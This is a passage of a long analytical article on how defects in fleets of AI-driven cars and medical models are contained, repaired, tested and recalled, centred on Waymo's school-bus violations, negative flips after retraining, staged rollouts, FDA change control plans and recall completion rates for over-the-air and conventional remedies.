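*D(t)* = 200 + 600·*e*^(−*t*/10).

About 380 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and 570 after half an hour. On an ordinary day, if each car needed help once in two hours of driving, the same 20 people would receive fewer than seven requests a minute and have time to spare. They become overloaded when each car needs help more often than about once every 39 minutes.

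| Change to the example | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Wait, including the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 40 staff instead of 20 | 400 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| A request every 20 minutes of driving | 400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Operator parks 400 cars beforehand | 200 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Operator parks 580 cars beforehand | 200 | 20 | 1 minute |

Preventing the queue by hiring would take about 73 staff, nearly four times as many, and most would have little to do on other days. Parking 580 cars does almost as much good without reducing the number of cars that carry passengers, because 20 staff can keep only 200 cars moving anyway. (Requests arrive unevenly in practice, so the waits would be somewhat longer.)

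However, the operator has to park the cars within the first few minutes, and cars on their way to park may meet dark traffic signals and send requests of their own. It helps to first answer the cars that are blocking a junction or a fire engine, even if others have waited longer.

It is less certain why Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in March 2026. The police reported a "system failure", which could mean a lost data connection, a failed central computer or software that mistakenly ordered the cars to stop. Each would need a different repair, and adding remote staff would not help in any of these cases if the staff could not connect to the cars. After the stoppage, China suspended new permits for robotaxis. Until someone establishes which shared service failed, regulators have little reason to assume that other companies' fleets lack the same weakness.

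### Criteria for a safe stop

An operator should decide where its units will stop before it needs to stop them. Braking on the spot is the easiest response to program, but it can leave a car on a railway crossing, in front of a fire station or in a fast lane. A better stop takes the car out of traffic and away from the hazard. But one passenger in Atlanta told AJC that her Waymo first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. The car also needs a way to find a safe place without relying on the defective part of the model.

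If many cars stop at once, they run out of space to park. At six metres per car, 600 cars need 3.6 kilometres of free kerb, and a car whose place is taken has to drive on. The operator can reserve depots and car parks across the city and assign each car a place, so that the cars don't all head for the same one.

Somebody must also be able to move a car after it has stopped. Zoox's car needed remote guidance to back away from the fire. If the connection fails or the remote staff are overloaded, people have to go to the cars. If 20 crews each need 15 minutes per car, including travel, clearing 600 cars takes seven and a half hours. Police officers and firefighters therefore need a way to move a car themselves, and passengers need doors that open without a command from the company. Making a car easier to move also makes it easier to steal or tamper with, which is an argument for giving only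 emergency services the means to move it.

Simply stopping a medical device may not be safe. If a model that warns of sepsis stops working and the screen shows no alerts, staff may conclude that no patient is at risk, so the device should clearly show that it is not monitoring anyone. If a device delivers a drug, both stopping and continuing at the last dose can harm the patient, so doctors have to choose the fallback for each treatment in advance.

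The hardest case for a driverless car is losing its network connection. If the car stops at once, a brief outage can block traffic across a city, but if it drives on indefinitely, it may enter a road that the operator has just closed to the fleet. A reasonable compromise is for the car to store the latest restrictions, continue at lower speed for a limited time and then park without help. The time limit should differ from car to car. If 800 cars lose the network together and all have a 15-minute limit, they will all look for parking at the same moment. If the limits are spread evenly between 10 and 40 minutes, about 27 cars will look for parking each minute during that period.

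Operators can test this by disconnecting cars on purpose, but disconnecting one car shows only whether that car can park. To find out whether there is enough kerb space, depot space and crews, they have to disconnect many cars at once, first in simulation and then at a quiet hour with crews standing by.

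## Repairing the model and testing the repair

Restricting a fleet leaves the defect in every unit. To remove it, engineers have to change software that works in nearly every other situation, and they may break something else or fix only one of several causes. Waymo ran into both problems with school buses. Its cars began driving past stopped buses after a routine update in 2025, and some still did so after the company sent out a repair.

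### An update that sent cars past school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a hinged stop sign, called a stop arm, and drivers must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars also had an older feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the older feature then made the car drive on while the stop arm was still out.

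Waymo told NHTSA that the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. An engineer who tested only the new prediction method could easily have missed the defect, because the predictions caused the behaviour only through the older feature, which nobody had changed.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release; broad deployment follows in mid-September |
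| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in all affected cars, step by step |
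| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall for 3,067 systems |

Media reports prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. Waymo's own monitoring detected the 22 September event, which led to no citation.

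The hotfix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over making way for other vehicles, and included other improvements around school buses. Waymo links the defect to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, but knows of no collision that it caused.

### Why the violations continued

All 519 buses of the Austin school district carry cameras. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported that the cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo links only 12 citations to the defect, so at least seven of the 19 violations either had another cause or had not yet been linked to it.

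On 5 November Waymo assured Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five more violations had followed, one while a student was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the hotfix until 17 November, so it had plainly announced the repair too early. The five violations are weak evidence against the hotfix, because the cars may have had the old software.

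The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Tanya Topka, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but would not suspend its service, because it considered the update sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

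School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Most or all of the five new ones must have involved cars with the hotfix. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the cars in the videos never visibly stopped or slowed, whereas Waymo's explanation concerns cars that had stopped or were stopping. Changing the order of priorities will not help if a car fails to recognise the bus's signals.

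The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, described another pattern, in which the cars treated a bus like an ordinary stop sign. Drivers stop at a stop sign and then go. Software that applied the same rule to a bus's stop arm would also pass the bus, even if it correctly identified who was blocking whom.

The violation of 12 January 2026 involved a human error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and a car behind it followed, but no crash occurred.

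The car had stopped correctly, so better recognition of buses would have helped only if the car had then not needed to ask the question. The question also combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" did not show which one the agent had got wrong. On 3 December, more than five weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance around school buses in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

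The trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its account *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the board had not determined a cause. The board later added a 25 March violation to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The investigation was still open in November 2026. Koopman expects reports on such investigations to take 12 to 24 months.

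### Did the repair help?

Before the hotfix was complete, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. Harris (2026) put the total at 25 in a column of 8 April, which leaves six after 14 November. Roughly 15 school weeks passed between that date and the violation of 25 March, so the rate had fallen to about 0.4 a week. This drop is consistent with a repair that removed one important cause and left others.

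On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the hotfix. In Austin's tally most came before it, so the agency must have counted differently. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA listed eight citations from Austin and kept confidential how many incidents Waymo had reported.

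Most incidents can occur after a repair that worked fairly well, because the period after the repair is longer. If a fleet has 10 incidents in the eight weeks before a repair and 15 in the 35 weeks after it, 60% of the incidents occur after the repair, even though the weekly rate has fallen by about two thirds. NHTSA needs the incident dates and the number of bus encounters to tell whether this happened.

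Waymo said in November that it had received no school-bus citations since March. At 0.4 violations a week, Austin's cameras alone would have recorded about eight in those roughly 20 school weeks. If violations were independent and the cars met as many buses as before, the chance of recording none would be about 1 in 3,000. If Waymo's statement is complete, something other than the November hotfix probably improved, perhaps the software or the remote assistance. But a car can be cited only if a camera records it or a police officer sees it, and many buses outside Austin have no cameras.

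Human drivers commit nearly all the violations in Austin. The district had issued more than 7,000 to all drivers when Waymo had received 24. Comparisons of the rates per vehicle depend on the assumed number of cars and the area covered. Harris uses 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin and just over 100 Waymo cars, and finds that a Waymo car was 65 times as likely to pass a bus illegally. Koopman assumes 200 Waymo cars and a smaller area, and gets a rate of 12% for Waymo and about 1% for human drivers.

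Both comparisons are per vehicle, but a robotaxi drives for much of the day and meets far more school buses than a private car does. If it meets ten times as many, Harris's ratio falls from 65 to 6.5 and Koopman's from 12 to 1.2. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a local station that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week nationwide and that he was confident they did better than humans (Education Week (2026)). His statement included no violation rate to compare with the human one.

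About 98% of the drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. A fine gives a person a reason to drive differently, but ticketing a Waymo car does not affect how that car or any other Waymo drives until engineers change the software.

### Four ways to change the software

Engineers can retrain the model on new examples, write a rule, change the map or move a threshold.

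Retraining is the only one of these that can improve recognition. If the model misses buses with an unusual arrangement of lights, engineers add pictures of such buses to the training data and train it again. The improvement may extend to buses that were not in the pictures. In early December the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses from different makers, and Waymo brought two cars to a car park for a four-hour session. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reported that Waymo updated its software a couple of weeks later, but violations continued.

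A car park has different buses but few of the conditions found on a street, such as low sun, hills, or other drivers who ignore the stop arm. Engineers also cannot easily tell what a retrained model has learned. It may have learned to recognise the stop arm, or only the yellow paint in the same pictures. And because the model uses the same weights for many other things, retraining is the repair most likely to break something else.

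A hand-written rule is quicker to add and easier to check. A school district can understand "Do not move while a stop arm is out", and a tester can try it. Waymo's hotfix worked much like such a rule. However, the rule takes effect only if the car detects the stop arm, so it does not help when the car misses one. Rules also conflict. A car that must never move while a stop arm is out may block an ambulance, and an exception for ambulances would be close to the feature that caused the original defect.

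A map change keeps the model out of situations it handles badly. Koopman notes that school districts publish their bus stops and times, and that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo could have used these to avoid buses while it worked on the model. But this would not have changed the model, which could still have encountered a late bus or one on a school outing. Waymo's first freeway restriction in 2026 had the same limitation.

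Many models output a score, and the software acts if the score exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, cars meet 1,000 school buses with active signals and 20,000 vehicles that look similar, such as parked buses and yellow trucks. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 might reduce the missed buses from 20 to 5 and raise the needless stops from 20 to 400. Each needless stop carries a small risk of a rear-end collision. Even with the lower threshold, cars would still miss any bus that the model scores near zero.

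None of the four corrects a wrong answer from a remote assistant. An operator can address such errors by splitting the question in two, showing the assistant a clearer picture, or programming the car to ignore a "No" while its own sensors still detect a stop arm. The last option would make the car wait longer whenever the sensors are wrong and the assistant is right.

### How a better model can get old cases wrong

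Training lowers the average error over many examples, and nothing in that average protects any particular one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) gives this as the reason why an update can lose cases that used to work. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. In a positive flip, the old model was wrong and the new one is right. With *N* test cases, the negative flip rate is

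*NFR* = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / *N*.

Suppose engineers test both models on 10,000 cases.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 |

Accuracy rises from 95% to 96% because the 250 positive flips outnumber the 150 negative ones. The negative flip rate is 1.5%. If a company publishes only the accuracy, it reports a gain of one percentage point and omits the 150 new failures in its fleet.

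Negative flips can be worse than the failures they replace. People who supervise a driver-assistance system learn where it is reliable and pay less attention there. A driver may therefore be unprepared for a new failure at a junction the car has handled for a year, but would be ready for one at a known bad spot. Similarly, a doctor who has learned when to trust a diagnostic model may miss a new error in a type of case it used to get right.

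Adding training data does not rule out negative flips. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures them in models that differ from their predecessors only in having had more training data. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) found that they still occurred when developers started with the old model and continued training it on new data. It also found them among the training examples, at a higher rate than on examples held back for validation. Putting a case into the training data therefore does not guarantee that the next version will handle it.

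Developers can reduce the number of flips in several ways. In distillation, they train the new model to reproduce both the right answers and the old model's outputs. *Positive-Congruent Training* uses focal distillation, which gives extra weight to the examples the old model got right, so that the new model is freer to depart from the old one's mistakes. Developers can also average the outputs of several models, since many flips come from chance differences in how each model was trained. Each car then has to run several models, unless developers train a single model to imitate the group.

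Developers can also limit the negative flip rate. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that requires the rate to be zero or below a given constant, and turns this requirement into a distillation term for training. The 2026 method instead keeps the existing model and adds a veto that can withhold its answers. The developers set the veto's threshold on held-back images to limit how many correct answers it suppresses. The veto can withhold a correct answer but can't replace it with a wrong one. As with two channels that disagree, this helps only if the system can do something safe without an answer.

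An update can also make a model more fragile without changing its answers on the original test images. The new model may still classify an image correctly but fail on a slightly altered copy that the old model classified correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* treats this as a separate kind of regression, which a flip count on unaltered images does not detect.

A low overall flip rate can hide a dangerous group of flips. If ten of the 10,000 test cases contain school buses and all ten flip, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. Testers should therefore count flips separately for each safety-critical situation and hold back a release if any of those cases fails.

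They should also compare what the whole car does, not only what each model outputs. Waymo never said whether its new predictions were less accurate in general, and they may have been better. The negative flip was in the car's behaviour, which changed from waiting to driving on.

Some defects introduced by software updates do not involve a trained model. In May 2026 Tesla recalled 218,868 cars over a display fault in software version 2026.8.6, which could delay the rear-view camera's image when the driver shifted into reverse (Quartz (2026)). A closer parallel to Waymo's case is an October 2021 update to the test version of FSD, after which some cars braked unexpectedly and some safety features shut off. According to Teague's *Tesla self-driving recall sees over 11,700 EVs returned to sender*, Tesla withdrew the update, quickly issued a corrected one and then recalled the cars.

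Going back to the previous version removes every negative flip at once and needs little new testing, because the fleet has already driven with that version. It also removes every improvement, so if the update repaired an older defect, that defect returns.

### Testing the repair on part of the fleet

Before installing a repaired model in any car, engineers can run it on recordings of past encounters, which is quick and puts nobody at risk. This works well for testing recognition, because the recorded images are the same whichever model processes them. It works less well for testing driving decisions. If the new software brakes where the old software drove on, the car behind in the recording can't react, so engineers need to simulate its reaction.

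In a staged rollout, the operator releases the update to a small part of the fleet first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose it installs an update in 150 of its 3,000 cars and waits 14 days. If each car meets a certain trigger once in 50 days, the 150 cars together meet it 150 × 14 / 50 = 42 times. If the update makes a car fail at one trigger in twenty, the chance that all 42 encounters go well is

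0.95⁴² ≈ 0.12.

The operator would thus miss the fault about 12% of the time and send it to the whole fleet. Rarer faults escape more easily.

| Test stage | Encounters | A 5% fault escapes | A 1% fault escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 cars for 14 days | 42 | 12% | 66% |
| 150 cars for 28 days | 84 | 1.3% | 43% |
| 150 cars for 14 days, then 600 cars for 7 days | 126 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 600 cars for 14 days | 168 | 0.02% | 18% |

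These figures assume that the operator notices every failure. If it notices only one in ten, the 5% fault goes undetected in the first test 81% of the time, so good monitoring matters as much as the number of cars.

They also assume that the cars encounter the trigger at the usual rate during the test. Waymo's August 2025 release reached most of the fleet by mid-September, before the first known school-bus event on 22 September. Either no such event happened in the early stages of the rollout or nobody noticed one. Cars testing a release in July encounter almost no school buses, however large the test group is. For seasonal triggers, testers have to rely on recordings, simulation or staged encounters on a closed site.

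If an update is a repair, a slow rollout lets failures continue in the cars still waiting for it. In the example from the earlier estimates, 3,000 unrepaired cars have 3 failures a day. If the operator first tests the repair on 150 cars for 14 days, the other 2,850 have about 40 failures in that time. Updating every car at once would avoid these failures but risk a regression. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the repair introduces a new fault, as frequent and as serious as the old one, and that the operator needs 14 days to find the fault and withdraw the update. The expected number of new failures is then 10% of 42, or about 4.

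With these numbers, updating the whole fleet immediately is clearly better. The answer changes if the old defect rarely causes harm or the new fault could be much more serious. For example, an operator whose defect scrapes a bumper every six weeks has little reason to hurry.

Restrictions can remove much of the conflict. If the operator keeps the rest of the fleet away from the trigger while 150 cars test the repair, few of the other cars fail and the test can run as long as necessary. Waymo took 12 days to install its hotfix, and the Austin district reported five violations in that period. Keeping cars with the old software away from school buses would probably have prevented most of them.

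### The objection to repairing defects one by one

Aerospace engineers use the term "fly-fix-fly" for operating a system, fixing whatever goes wrong and operating it again. Koopman, Kane and Black argue in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that this process alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe. They accept that it can improve safety, especially in a system that is already nearly perfect and needs only small fixes.

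Their first complaint is that developers stop counting a failure once they have fixed it. A record with twenty repaired failures then looks as clean as one with none. This would be fair only if the developers had found and proved the true cause of each failure, which is especially difficult when the repair is retraining a model.

There may also be too many remaining faults to fix one at a time. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours. If ten equally frequent faults cause all the failures, fixing them makes the system nearly perfect. If 10,000 equally rare faults cause them, fixing the first ten lowers the failure rate by only 0.1%. Koopman and his co-authors expect driving to resemble the second case, with a long tail of rare failures.

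Each repair can introduce a new fault. If field testing is the only evidence, testers have to reset the count of safe miles to zero after every fix. Waymo's fleet would take almost two years to drive the 275 million miles needed for a comparison with human drivers, so a company that changed its software every two months would never reach that total.

The school-bus case supports much of this. Waymo's earlier miles did not predict how the August release would behave, and the first repair left other causes in place. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how anyone can trust the next announcement of a fix after two fixes have failed. He counts the November update and the December recall as separate attempts, but the recall covered the same update. Waymo did make another change after the car-park session, and that did not end the violations either.

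A reader commenting on Koopman's article argued that overall safety should decide, and that a weakness in a few rare situations may be acceptable if driverless cars prevent many deaths and injuries. There is good evidence for that benefit. IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were involved in crashes that police would normally record at a rate 68% lower than human drivers.

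Koopman applies a stricter standard, under which a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. He concludes that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operating limits until it had solved the problem.

The district's demand would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and many passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often. That is a serious argument against the demand. But avoiding known bus stops at known times would have kept most of the service running, and a low average crash rate is no reason to reject a restriction that disrupts so little of the service.

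To answer the objection about method, a developer needs evidence besides miles driven. Koopman and his co-authors allow for arguments that combine field experience with rigorous engineering analysis. For the school-bus hotfix, the developer would have to show which recorded violations it prevents, which it does not, and what else it changes in the car's behaviour. If seven of 19 violations remain unexplained, the repair is incomplete, no matter how many miles the cars then drive safely.

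### Approving changes to medical models in advance

An American carmaker can send new driving software to its cars without NHTSA's prior approval. A medical device maker usually needs FDA permission before selling a device, and again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can be such a change. If each new version needs a new application, patients may spend months with a model that its manufacturer already knows how to improve.

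In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer may make the changes the plan describes without applying again, provided it follows the plan's procedure exactly.

In guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan for changing a model, in three parts. The first describes the planned changes in enough detail for the agency to judge them. The second sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one might affect another.

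For a model that predicts sepsis, a plan might allow retraining once a year on records from new hospitals. The protocol could require the new version to detect at least 80% of cases in test records not used for training, without raising more false alarms than the old one. The manufacturer cannot release a version under the plan if it detects only 78%. When a version meets both requirements, the manufacturer documents the result, revises the instructions and installs the update.

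Pass marks of this kind can hide negative flips. Among 1,000 patients with sepsis, the old version might detect 800 and the new one 820. The new version meets the target, but it might detect 80 patients the old one missed and miss 60 the old one detected. If most of those 60 belong to one group, such as patients with kidney disease, doctors who treat that group now have a worse device. A manufacturer can guard against this by setting a limit on negative flips and a separate pass mark for each important group.

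A plan covers only foreseen changes that keep the device within its intended use, so it may not cover the repair of an unexpected defect. Under the FDA's general rules for software, such a repair may still not need a new application if it only restores the device to its authorised specification. Retraining seldom fits that description neatly, because it also alters the model's behaviour for other patients.

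The FDA approves the method of making a new version but does not examine the version before it reaches patients, so much depends on the records used to test it. If they come from large teaching hospitals, a retrained model can pass every test and still do badly in a small rural clinic. A plan can let a manufacturer adapt the model to each hospital, which would reduce this problem but leave the manufacturer with hundreds of versions to test and monitor.

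## Recalls and getting the repair to every unit

In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls vehicles must offer a free repair and report how many vehicles have received it. Owners can ignore the offer, and in a typical recall about a third of the vehicles still lack the repair more than a year later. Over-the-air updates reach nearly all recalled vehicles, but a high installation rate doesn't prove that the repair works.

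### From investigation to recall

Manufacturers must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists or risk civil penalties, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Often the manufacturer finds the defect itself. If NHTSA suspects one first, it opens a preliminary evaluation, in which it studies complaints and questions the manufacturer. If the evidence warrants it, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, in which it gathers more data and often runs its own vehicle tests. Its investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility has reached this stage.

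If NHTSA finds a defect and the manufacturer does not issue a recall, a panel considers whether the agency needs to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall before that, and some investigations end without one. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency had opened it in 2022, so even the first stage of an investigation can last longer than several generations of driving software.

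A recall begins with a defect report, which identifies the vehicles, summarises the safety problem and sets out the plan for a free remedy. The manufacturer then has 60 days to notify owners by first-class mail. If the final remedy isn't ready, the manufacturer must send an interim notice and write again later. It must also report progress quarterly for two years and then annually for three. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) describes these duties. Once a vehicle reaches a certain age, the manufacturer no longer has to repair it for free.

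Federal law does not require private owners to accept a repair, though it bans dealers from selling new cars with open recalls and rental companies from renting out recalled cars.

NHTSA can also open a recall query if it doubts that a remedy works or that the recall covers enough vehicles. In October 2026 it opened one into Ford Maverick pickups whose rear-view camera image could freeze in reverse. Ford's 2024 recall called for dealers to update the software, but NHTSA had received five complaints of frozen images after the repair.

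European and Chinese authorities have more control over software before it reaches a car. European authorities approve each type of car before sale, so an update that changes an approved feature may need new approval. Under EU Regulation 2018/858, a manufacturer whose vehicles present a serious risk must take corrective measures and inform the authorities immediately. National authorities can order a recall, and the European Commission can require measures across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

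In China, the State Administration for Market Regulation oversees recalls and can order them. A notice it issued with the industry ministry in February 2025 requires manufacturers to file details of an over-the-air update before sending it, and forbids them to use updates to conceal defects.

### One owner or two million

Waymo owns all its cars and knows which software each one runs. It can keep a car at the depot until the repair is installed, so it can repair every car without persuading anyone. It installed its school-bus hotfix in 12 days. A release that reduced collisions with gates and chains took seven weeks to reach the whole fleet. An operator that owns its cars can choose how fast to release an update and may go slowly to catch regressions.

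A manufacturer has less control over updates to cars owned by the public. The car needs a data connection, and the owner may have to agree to the installation and leave the car parked until it finishes. Some owners put off updates because an earlier one changed something they liked. The manufacturer can send reminders or switch off driver assistance until the owner installs the update, but few defects would justify disabling the whole car.

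A recall letter goes to the vehicle's owner, which in Waymo's case is the company that wrote the software. Passengers, cyclists and school districts receive no letter, so they have to rely on the public filing and news reports.

### How many vehicles receive the repair

NHTSA calculates a recall's completion rate as

*vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)*.

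Vehicles that a mechanic inspected and found not to need the repair count as remedied. To compare recalls of different ages, the agency uses the fifth quarterly report, about 15 months after the remedy becomes available. It relies on the manufacturers' figures, which it cannot verify independently.

The completion rate for recalls of 2014 to 2018 was 60%, according to NHTSA's *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021). For recalls of 2010 to 2022, the major manufacturers had remedied 61% of vehicles by the fifth quarter, according to the agency's January 2025 report. The annual rate was lowest in 2015, at 52%, and highest in 2022, at 69%.

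Older cars are harder to reach because they change hands and the manufacturer loses track of their owners, while new cars still return to dealers for warranty work. In recalls issued in 2022, the repair rate was 78% when the oldest vehicles were from model year 2022, 70% when they were from 2018, and 38% when they were from 2015. The decline with age is uneven, partly because one large recall can dominate a year's figure.

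Recalls with slower remedies also tend to have lower completion rates. NHTSA found a completion rate of about 80% when owners learned of an available remedy within 60 days of the defect report, but only about 50% when they had to wait a year. Owners may lose interest while they wait. The age of the cars may also explain some of the difference, since the recalls with the longest delays included Takata's air bag recalls, which involved many old cars.

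NHTSA doesn't publish a separate completion rate for over-the-air remedies, but Tesla's quarterly reports give a rough idea. In a recall of 1.85 million cars whose software might not detect an unlatched bonnet, 98.9% had the remedy by the fifth report and 99.3% by the eighth, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). The Autopilot recall reached 98.4% by its fifth report.

Tesla's air-bag recalls make a useful comparison because the manufacturer is the same. In NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026), 125 of 194 cars (64%) had been repaired by the fifth report. In NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026), 340 of 487 (70%) had been repaired. Both recalls are very small, but their completion rates are close to the national average. Tesla's high rates for software recalls are therefore probably due to how the repair is delivered, not to unusually diligent owners.

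The table shows how many of a million recalled vehicles would remain defective by the fifth quarterly report at each rate.

| Recall | Remedied | Still defective, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls of 2022 with vehicles from 2015 onwards | 38% | 620,000 |
| Owners waited a year for the remedy | about 50% | 500,000 |
| All recalls, 2014–2018 (history) | 60% | 400,000 |
| All recalls, 2010–2022 | 61% | 390,000 |
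| All recalls of 2022 | 69% | 310,000 |
| Remedy available within 60 days | about 80% | 200,000 |
| Autopilot, over the air | 98.4% | 16,000 |
| Unlatched bonnet, over the air | 98.9% | 11,000 |

In the earlier example, an unrepaired unit failed once in 1,000 days on average. In a fleet of a million vehicles, a completion rate of 69% would leave 310 failures a day, and a rate of 98.4% would leave 16.

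Some of the cars counted as unrepaired may no longer exist, since the Autopilot recall includes cars from 2012. By January 2026, Tesla had reported none of the recalled cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, so any that were wrecked before being repaired still count as unrepaired. The repair rate for cars still on the road is therefore probably higher than the official 98.8%.

The speed of the repair matters as well as the final completion rate. At the end of March 2024, more than three months after Tesla filed the Autopilot recall, NHTSA recorded about 209,000 cars that still lacked the remedy. Most of them received it over the next six months.

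Reaching the remaining owners takes much more effort. In the recall of Takata's air bags, which have killed 27 people in the United States, manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly by letter, phone, email and social media, and offered loan cars and mobile repairs. According to GAO, they achieved a repair rate of almost 80%. A manufacturer could use the same methods for cars that have lost their data connection.

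### The Autopilot recall and the inquiry into its remedy

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that maintains the car's speed and its distance to the car ahead (Traffic-Aware Cruise Control) and keeps it in its lane (Autosteer). In 2021 NHTSA began investigating whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive, and in June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis.

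NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Among the remaining 467, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) lists 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. Drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was easy to switch on and capable enough to inspire confidence, but had weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention.

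NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall on 12 December. AgriNews (2023) reported that Tesla disputed the agency's conclusion at the time, but NHTSA later wrote that its analysis aligned with what Tesla had concluded in the filing.

The remedy, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes, had five parts:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this option on, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would switch off both functions, and the car would slow noticeably.
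- The car would check the driver's attention more strictly when approaching traffic lights and stop signs off the highway.
- It would also monitor the driver more closely just after Autopilot was switched on.
- Drivers whom the system had forced out of Autopilot three or five times, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera, would lose Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings would be larger and higher on the screen.

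The first part addresses a dangerous confusion in the original setting, where turning the wheel could cancel Autosteer while cruise control kept the car moving at speed. A driver who had not noticed could believe that the car was still steering. But in cars that received the remedy as an update, the new option was off unless the owner found it in a menu and turned it on. The owner could turn it off again, and NHTSA's testers found that they could do so even while driving.

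On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the engineering analysis and opened recall query RQ24009 into the remedy. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries among them. All 20 fell into the three crash types the agency had identified before the recall.

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
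| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| The car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| The driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The proportions are almost the same. If the remedy had worked much better against one type of crash than the others, they should have changed, though 20 crashes are too few to reveal a moderate change. Halving all three types would also have left the proportions the same, so they can't show whether the remedy reduced crashes overall. To judge that, NHTSA needed to know how far the cars had driven. It asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy.

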